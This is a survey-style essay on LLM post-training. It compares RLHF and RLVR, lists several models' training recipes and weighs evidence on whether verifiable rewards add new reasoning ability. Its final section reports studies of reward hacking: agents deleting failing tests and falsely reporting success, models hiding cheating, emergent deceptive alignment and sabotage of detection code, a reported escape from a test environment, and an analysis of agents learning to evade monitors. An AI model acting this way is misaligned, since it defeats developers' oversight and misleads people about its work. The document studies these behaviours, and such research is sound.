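Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, are more cautious about combining the two kinds of update, warning that large SFT updates can overwrite finer improvements from reinforcement learning. They propose organizing the subject by where the training answers come from, instead of by what they call historical labels, such as RLHF for alignment and RLVR for reasoning. Off-policy learning uses answers from outside the current model, such as demonstrations or stored preference pairs, while on-policy learning uses answers that the current model has just generated.

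Zhao and colleagues divide methods into off-policy and on-policy, which splits preference learning in two. Offline DPO is grouped with SFT as off-policy, while RLHF and RLVR share a section under on-policy. The form of the feedback is secondary in their scheme, and there too they group RLHF and RLVR together, as methods that learn from a reward. They also think both usually have the same effect, which is to shift probability among things the model can already do. None of their main categories separates human preferences from checked answers.

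Zhao and colleagues have a practical reason for putting the source of answers first. Suppose a model tends to drop a minus sign in the third line of a solution. Expert example solutions don't contain this mistake, so SFT on them gives the model no practice noticing and correcting it. On-policy training does, because the model makes the mistake during training and gets a low reward when the final answer is wrong. But on-policy training has little to reinforce if the model almost never finds a good solution, and example answers can help with that. Both points apply whether the reward comes from a verifier or a reward model. Zhao and colleagues present their categories as a way to compare methods, and accept that a method's usual effect may differ between settings.

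The mathematics does not require this arrangement. Wang and colleagues use one formula throughout, yet they have separate chapters for RLVR, on-policy preference methods and offline DPO. Their table of contents alone does not show how much the chapters have in common.

### Preference data and verifiers in the same model

The practical argument for this view comes from how particular models are trained. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a common recipe in which reinforcement learning follows SFT, and the reward may reflect correctness, human or model preferences, or conciseness. Many developers use more than one of these rewards.

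Wang and colleagues describe four stages in DeepSeek-R1's training. The first was SFT on selected examples of long reasoning. The second used GRPO on reasoning tasks, with rules that scored accuracy, format and whether the reasoning kept to one language. For the third, the developers had the model generate many answers, selected the best, and combined them with other material for SFT on about 800,000 examples. The fourth was another round of GRPO, which kept the rules for reasoning tasks and added reward models trained on preference data for helpfulness and safety.

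Olmo 3's reasoning version (November 2025) was trained in the opposite order, with SFT first, then DPO and finally RLVR. Its developers dropped the KL penalty from GRPO and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so in a group with two correct answers out of eight, the coefficient would be +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. They also discarded groups in which every answer earned the same reward and replaced them with new ones.

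Lambert lists the post-training stages of Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), a small Nvidia model, as SFT, then RLVR in several environments, then RLHF. The reward comes from verifiers in the second stage and from preferences in the third.

Rufus-Air (September 2026) has a much longer sequence. Chang and colleagues put a publicly available pre-trained model through SFT and then seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general tool use, coding as an agent, web search and finally RLHF.

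Programs supplied the rewards for reasoning and coding. In the instruction-following stage, Python functions checked constraints such as the number of paragraphs, and a language model judged rubric items that code could not check, such as whether an answer avoided shellfish dishes for a user who had mentioned an allergy. Rules and tests supplied the rewards for general tool use and agentic coding, while a language model judged the results of web searches.

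Chang and colleagues introduced preferences in the last stage, using an openly available reward model and collecting no new human judgments. They took about 76,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored its labels during training, and used GRPO to train their model to write answers that the reward model scored higher. They added this stage partly because answers had become longer without becoming more useful, and partly because no earlier stage had explicitly checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content.

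RLHF raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a set of difficult open-ended prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the instruction-following and maths tests that the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points. A language model determined the win rates by comparing answers, so this test was much closer to the training reward than a maths test would have been.

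Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. They put accuracy checks early and the reward model last, so that the model being trained would have less time to learn the reward model's weaknesses. They made an exception for the judge in the instruction-following stage, which they used early because the model already followed instructions fairly well and so had little room to exploit it. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage.

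Meta combined the different rewards in a single stage for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then training in which a larger Meta model gives feedback on each token the smaller one writes, and finally reinforcement learning with reward models, verifiers and measures of task success. The team also collected examples from the larger model's reinforcement learning and RLHF runs and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, so both kinds of reward influenced the training data too.

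| Model | Order of post-training | Where preference judgments enter | Where verifiers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR, more SFT, mixed reinforcement learning | Last stage, through reward models | Second and last stages |
| Olmo 3 (reasoning version) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO stage | Last stage |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | SFT, RLVR, RLHF | Last stage | Middle stage |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six stages with checked or judged rewards, RLHF | Last stage, through a reward model | Five of the six stages before RLHF |
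| Muse Glimmer | SFT, feedback from a larger model, mixed reinforcement learning | Last stage, through reward models | Last stage |

Lambert makes the same point in his lecture on reasoning models. He says that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms and that developers now train with mixed rewards, rubrics and various tools. He calls the clean distinction between the two "pedagogical, but in practice rare".

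The recipes support his view for whole models, since all five used both preference judgments and verifiers, but they support it less well for individual stages. The reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used only rules, and the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air used a reward model with a length penalty. A survey writer could still correctly label most of these stages as RLHF or RLVR, even though neither label would describe the finished model.

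### What the reward measures

The formula does not show whether a reward expresses values or correctness, or whether it matches what the developer wanted, because the reward enters it only as a number. For example, three GRPO runs could each give a reward of 1 to two of eight answers. In the first run, those two answers are correct sums. In the second, they are refusals to write a phishing email. In the third, they are phishing emails, rewarded because the developer reversed the reward by mistake. In all three runs, the rewarded answers get a coefficient of +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

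*DeepSeekMath* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the methods it covers fully trust the reward although no one can guarantee that it is reliable. Its example is PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the steps of maths solutions and about 20% of the marks are wrong. The paper at least lists the reward function as one of its three components, along with the data source and the algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' list, the reward is not a separate item because it is part of what determines the coefficient.

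People can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about whether RLVR is an alignment technique or a capability technique, because they disagree about the purpose of the reward and the meaning of "alignment".

Fitting the formula is also a weak test of whether two methods are the same, since pre-training fits it too. The claim that RLHF and RLVR are one method is convincing when both use GRPO, because the source of answers, the algorithm and the stabilizing term can then all be identical. It is less convincing when one uses DPO and the other GRPO, which usually differ in all three.

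Defenders can reply that methods are comparable because the formula leaves out what the reward means. If two runs have the same reward, a researcher can change one other part and see what difference it makes. *DeepSeekMath* did this when it compared training on old answers with training on fresh ones. The formula also makes unfair comparisons easier to spot. In the same experiments, GRPO did better than training on correct samples from the current model. The paper attributes this to GRPO's coefficients, which vary with the reward and can be negative. But GRPO used a reward model and the other method used a rule, so the source of the reward also differed.

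This reply is sound, but it is strongest if developers can change the reward without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues describe the choice of prompts, the choice of answers and the gradient coefficient as independent aspects of RLVR, but in practice the best coefficient can depend on how reliable the reward is.

Chang and colleagues found this in the web-search stage of Rufus-Air, where a language model judged the results and could give partial credit. By their calculation, if one answer in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its GRPO advantage is +3.75. The advantage would be the same if that answer earned only 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. A small grading error can then have as much influence as a real solution. Without the division, the two advantages would be about 0.94 and 0.09. When the team trained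 both ways, the version without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the standard version at matching points in training.

Developers also adjust the KL penalty, which stabilizes training, to suit the reward. They usually drop it for single maths questions, but Lambert notes that some have brought it back for long tasks that use tools. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for reasoning problems and kept a small penalty for web search.

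The prompts must also suit the reward. Chang and colleagues tried instruction-following and agent tasks in their RLHF stage and found them unsuitable, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex constraints. GRPO would have run unchanged on those scores, but it would have trained the model on the reward model's mistakes.

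## Whether verifiable rewards add new ability or bring out existing ability

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because it can now solve problems it could not solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. In the second case, RLVR resembles preference learning as Rafailov and colleagues described it, and the label "capability technique" needs qualifying because the training makes an existing ability reliable rather than creating a new one.

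### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

Suppose a base model, meaning one before RLVR, solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After RLVR, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

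| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve half of the problems. A programmer who can run tests on 64 attempts and keep one that passes would do better with the base model. A rise in pass@1 is still useful to someone who wants one answer and cannot check it, even if the model gained no new ability.

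### Evidence that training mainly improves reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR with k as high as 1,024. In mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to AIME. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

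The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held back another 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Held-out problems, k = 1 | Held-out problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

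By the last step, the model had lost about 43 of the held-out problems at k = 256. Most of this loss came after step 150, when accuracy on held-out problems was rising only slowly. But one of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, Reinforce++, beat the base model at k = 256 by about half a point on the training problems, the held-out problems and a separate competition set. Margins this small fit almost no change better than they fit new abilities.

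The overlap between solved problems is more direct evidence. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

One reason for this pattern is that RLVR can reinforce only answers the model produces, so solutions the model almost never finds are unlikely to become more common. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) had already concluded in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* that models explored little beyond the solutions they could produce after SFT. But in their experiments, reinforcement learning improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@96, so it does not always narrow coverage.

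Yue and colleagues found a different pattern with distillation, here a form of SFT in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled version stayed well ahead at every k. In this comparison, distillation added solutions the base model could not find, while RLVR mostly made the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

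### Counting only correct reasoning

A high pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because some of its correct answers are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, for K up to 1,024. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each one several times. The team scored the solutions under three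 rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which were published after the base model's training data ended. But the base model also found correct reasoning within a few attempts on MATH-500 and AMC23, two older competition sets. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

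Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. They assume that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and the model reasons correctly 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is 0.49. In a large group, GRPO then gives correct reasoning an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.00 and flawed reasoning (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 = −0.43. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, although a flawed solution that reaches the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.20.

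This argument assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it explains how good reasoning becomes more common, not how it first appears. It therefore leaves open whether the ability is new. The gap that remains at K = 1,024 is better evidence for new ability.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses. They removed problems that were easy to guess, then read each model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could classify, and the trained model for four of six. The sample was tiny and came from a much smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues used. In Yue and colleagues' programming results, the base models also caught up with the trained models, and guessing is a less likely explanation there because a program rarely passes a full set of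 tests by luck.

Wen and colleagues' measure also has a weakness, because it relies on a model to judge the reasoning. If the judge tended to reject correct but untidy reasoning, it would penalize a base model more than a trained one. Repeating the judgment reduces random errors but would not remove this bias.

### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR brings out existing ability, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correctness.

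Random rewards should not favor any kind of answer, since right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn them. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, PPO's limit on changes in a token's probability, which GRPO also uses. With a limit of 20% in either direction, a token's probability can rise from 0.9 to 1 without reaching the limit, but training stops reinforcing a token that starts at 0.05 once its probability passes 0.06. Common habits can therefore increase more than rare ones. This model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards, and this model's answers tended to be better when they included it.

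Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same treatment, so a large gain on one model family may be poor evidence of what the model learned from the verifier. The result does not show that correct rewards are unnecessary in general.

Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning the model had seen test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the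 studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study compared copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Copies from mid-training, a late phase that uses more selected, high-quality data, sometimes improved a great deal with random rewards. Two copies that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards, so a model's current score is a poor guide to how much RLVR can improve it.

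In another experiment, the team trained two checkpoints of the same model on the same stored answers and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pre-training phase and the other from early mid-training. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never exceeded 9.5%. The difference must come from the models, because both received the same answers and rewards.

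However, the best run overstates the typical gain. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, so the 15 runs other than the best gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking out the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, even if the training did not. With answers written by the later copy itself, the average gain was 13.7 points, so that improvement did not depend on a single lucky run.

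### Errors in the baseline

Weak comparisons can also make existing ability look new. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains come partly from real improvement and partly from unequal numbers of attempts, models abstaining less often, and contamination.

The number of attempts can affect a model's score more than training does. Giving the base model in the earlier example 64 attempts instead of one would raise its score from 5% to 96% without any training. Tu and colleagues want researchers to give the base and trained models the same number of attempts (k), plot accuracy against k, and repeat each test with at least three random seeds. On AIME, the seed and sampling settings alone can shift a score by 3 to 5 points.

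They retested published models with one set of prompts and one verifier, averaging accuracy over 32 single attempts. These are their results for AIME 2024:

| Model | Reported score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Some scores fell sharply and others held up, including that of the model Wen and colleagues studied. The table covers only trained models, so it shows how much scores depend on the test conditions, but not how much each model improved over its base. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined the starting scores reported in papers on reinforcement learning, beginning with *Spurious Rewards*, and compared them with official and standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at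 least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, which are easy to add. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from learning the expected format.

In Tu and colleagues' contamination test, Qwen2.5-32B was given the first 80% of each problem and produced the right final answer for 60.0% of MATH-500 but only 3.3% of AIME 2025. A remembered answer can raise a base model's pass@k even if it appears in only one of many attempts. Old benchmarks may therefore exaggerate what Qwen base models could already do, so Wen and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 deserve more weight. Memory probably explains less of Yue and colleagues' programming results, since some of those problems dated from August 2024 to January 2025.

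### Longer training and longer problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The best-known attempt to do so is ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for longer, limits the model's drift with a KL penalty and periodically resets the training. According to Tu and colleagues, ProRL produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had done badly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, also cites ProRL as evidence that RLVR can expand what a model can do. Wen and colleagues report that AceReason-Nemotron, which was trained first on mathematics and then on programming, improved pass@k for k up to 1,024. It started from a distilled model, so RLVR built on reasoning already learned from a stronger model.

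Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation of how better reliability in each step can turn into new ability on problems that need several steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time.

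One study trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations in four artificial algebra systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Because the rules were invented, the models were unlikely to have seen the problems before. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse as average reward rose, which fits the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found.

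Wang, Li and colleagues say the model has gained a new capability, because they treat a success rate below about 2.3% as inability. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so by the large-k standard it could already solve the problem. The two standards agree again on longer problems. On a ten-step problem, the untrained model would succeed about six times in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost always fail, while the trained model would succeed 2.8% of the time. Here RLVR has made available a solution that no realistic amount of sampling would have found, although it only improved steps the model could already do.

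On the other side, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes relatively few tokens, mostly where the base model is uncertain, and promotes tokens the base model already favoured. Its method trains only at those points, using the base model's own answers and no reinforcement learning. On maths benchmarks, the method matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning, with a small fraction of the computation. This is good evidence that those benchmark gains did not require new abilities, but it does not rule out new abilities in longer runs or on problems with many more steps.

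Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Sampling a small base model 1,024 times would not produce such proofs, so the limits measured in 2025 are not limits on language models in general. But frontier developers also use more pre-training, other kinds of post-training, tools and much more computation per problem, so their results cannot show how much RLVR contributed.

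### How the surveys report the dispute

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that RLVR brings out existing ability, writing that it serves "chiefly to resharpen latent competencies" from pre-training. They present the Spurious Rewards results as a warning to test claims on more than one model family. They also cite work by Ma and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning is better at strengthening existing abilities and SFT at introducing new ones. They therefore advise developers to plan pre-training and reinforcement learning together, and to train weaker models on more mathematics and worked reasoning before RLVR.

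The surveys' contrast between aligning behaviour and incentivizing reasoning holds even if preference learning and RLVR both mainly select from what a model can already do. In that case, the contrast is about what developers want to select.

Liu and colleagues are less consistent. In their introduction, they credit reinforcement learning with unlocking problem-solving abilities "beyond their pre-trained knowledge", but soon afterwards they list how far RLVR does this as an open question. Later they report a finding that Qwen2.5 truly improved only with clean data and accurate rewards, and an argument that reinforcement learning for language models amounts to repeated SFT on filtered answers. They keep RLVR and alignment in separate branches throughout.

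Later surveys place the dispute under different topics. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers it as a debate about reasoning and calls it unresolved. It presents the argument that RLVR cannot extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens from outside the base model's distribution. This argument is inadequate because a language model gives almost every token some probability, so even a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance technically counts as inside the distribution. *Beyond the Black Box* covers the dispute in a section called "Reinforcement Learning for Alignment", which also credits reinforcement learning with enhancing reasoning.

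The dispute need not change the classifications of Zhang and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, which group techniques by purpose. A developer who wants a model to solve AIME problems on the first attempt can reasonably call RLVR a capability technique even if the base model would have solved them eventually. A classification based on where an ability comes from would put much of RLVR beside preference learning. Distillation, which most surveys treat as ordinary SFT, would then fit the capability category better than RLVR does.

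## How training on verifiable rewards affects honesty and safety

Developers use RLVR to improve a model's capabilities, but the training may also change how the model behaves. A verifier rewards every answer that passes its check, including one that passes by cheating. Since 2025, researchers have measured how this affects models' behavior, with mixed results.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

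Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program that calculates sales tax, and rewards it if all 40 unit tests pass. The model is meant to find and fix the fault, but it could also write code that recognizes the 40 test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If it can edit the test files, it could delete the tests that fail. It could also make the program stop before any test runs and report success. All of these get a reward of 1. If seven of eight attempts are honest failures and the eighth passes by deleting a test, the eighth gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65, the same as a real repair would receive.

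Writers on RLVR, including DeepSeek's researchers and Srivastava and Aggarwal, often present verifiable rewards as a protection against reward hacking. This is partly right, because a model can't earn reward through flattery when a rule just compares two numbers. But tests for a program are usually incomplete, and a model that works with files and commands may also be able to change the tests. The claim is much better supported for a maths problem with one known answer than for a long programming task.

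In everyday use, coding agents sometimes misrepresent their success. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found severe cases in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete.

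Agents cheat much more often when they are told that passing the tests is enough. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

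Models may also hide what they did. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). All these tests used finished models, so they show that cheating is common but not which stage of training produced it.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

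The strongest evidence that a verifiable reward can make a model behave worse comes from an Anthropic study of November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They continued pre-training an already pre-trained model on text that included descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks. One way was to end the program early with the exit code for success. They then ran reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training, chosen because they knew the model could cheat on them.

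The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At the same point in training, its scores rose sharply on every measure of misaligned behaviour, although the team had not trained it to misbehave in these other ways. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

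Ordinary RLHF safety training, which used chat-like prompts, only partly corrected the misbehavior. Afterwards the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating, for example by penalizing it during training.

The most surprising remedy was to change one line of the instructions to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method the team calls inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model learns from pre-training data to associate cheating with other bad conduct. If the developer permits cheating, learning to cheat no longer implies a general willingness to break rules.

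This result also shows a limit of the mathematical view of post-training. A successful cheat earned the same reward with or without the extra line, and the same algorithm turned that reward into a coefficient. But the effects on behavior were very different because the context gave the cheating a different meaning.

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating likely by describing the tricks in advance and choosing vulnerable tasks, so their study does not show how often ordinary RLVR leads to this outcome. A training run without successful cheating would probably not have the same effect. But the study does show that training on code can affect more than a model's ability to code. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), an August 2026 study by Anthropic also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

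*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why penalties may not solve the problem. The essay responds to a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

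Baum analyses a situation in which an agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success earns 1 point, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. The monitor catches 10% of violations, and the penalty for each one caught is 3 points. Obeying then earns 0.4 on average, while breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6. Doubling the penalty to 6 points would lower the average for breaking the rule to 0.3, making obedience the better choice. But if the agent learns to avoid the monitor and gets caught only 2% of the time, breaking the rule earns 0.78 even with the larger penalty.

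Training can therefore make an agent better at avoiding detection as well as at the task. Baum adds that an agent may learn to obey safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training, which fits the difference between chats and tool use in the Anthropic study. The analysis covers what reward optimization can favour, and how often this happens depends on how good the monitor is and how often the agent attempts violations during training.

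### Unanswerable questions

Most verifiers give no reward for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained this way should learn to answer every question.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this happens. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using PPO and a rule that checked the answers. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know.

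On a set of unanswerable maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell substantially for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, in most cases to below 10%. One of the sets covered factual questions outside mathematics.

In the original version of one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues removed the words "starting with 1", which left many possible answers. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

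The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. They had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite the problems by removing necessary information, making it vague, or adding impossible conditions, among other changes. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Standard RLVR | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths word problems, "I don't know" | 8% | 85% |
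| Unanswerable factual questions, "I don't know" | 9% | 99% |
| Unanswerable competition problems, "I don't know" | 2% | 90% |
| Grade-school maths, accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC23, accuracy | 57% | 50% |

The same verifier and algorithm could therefore make a model more or less willing to admit ignorance, depending on the problems and what earned a reward. The remedy was less reliable for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which reached only 4% on the word problems with the 10% mixture and needed a 30% mixture to improve much. Accuracy on ordinary problems often fell by a few points.

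Shi and colleagues interpret the gain on factual questions as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but this may be too generous. All the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to nearly every factual question would also have scored well. The training data also contained mistakes. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's changes had not produced a proper unanswerable problem, so some rewards probably taught the model to give up on questions it could have answered.

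Refusing to guess is only one part of honesty about uncertainty. A model should also be more confident when it is more likely to be right. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions, using calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. For each group of related models, they measured accuracy and calibration on the questions that all of them had attempted:

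| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Distilled version (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement learning version | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Distilled version (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement learning version | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
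| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Every reasoning model attempted far more questions than the ordinary model it was compared with. But SFT on another model's reasoning reduced abstention almost as much as reinforcement learning did, so the reduction is not specific to RLVR. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has similar drawbacks.

Calibration worsened in the Qwen models and improved considerably from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, though R1 was still badly overconfident. RLVR was only part of R1's training, so it is unclear whether verifiers caused either the improvement or the drop in abstentions. Shi and colleagues tested the same models before and after RLVR, so their maths experiments are better evidence of its effects.

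### Harmful requests before and after training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that RLVR usually had little effect on whether models refused to help with harmful requests. One might have expected it to weaken these refusals as well as admissions of ignorance, since both require a model to withhold an answer. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested models on five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 in total, covering hate speech, polarizing topics, physical danger and other kinds of harm. Two other models graded the answers, one on a scale from 0 to 4 and the other as harmful or harmless.

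Averaged over six RLVR runs, the harmfulness score fell by only 0.02 points and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained by SFT on written reasoning, the score rose by an average of 0.83 points and the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining a model's safety.

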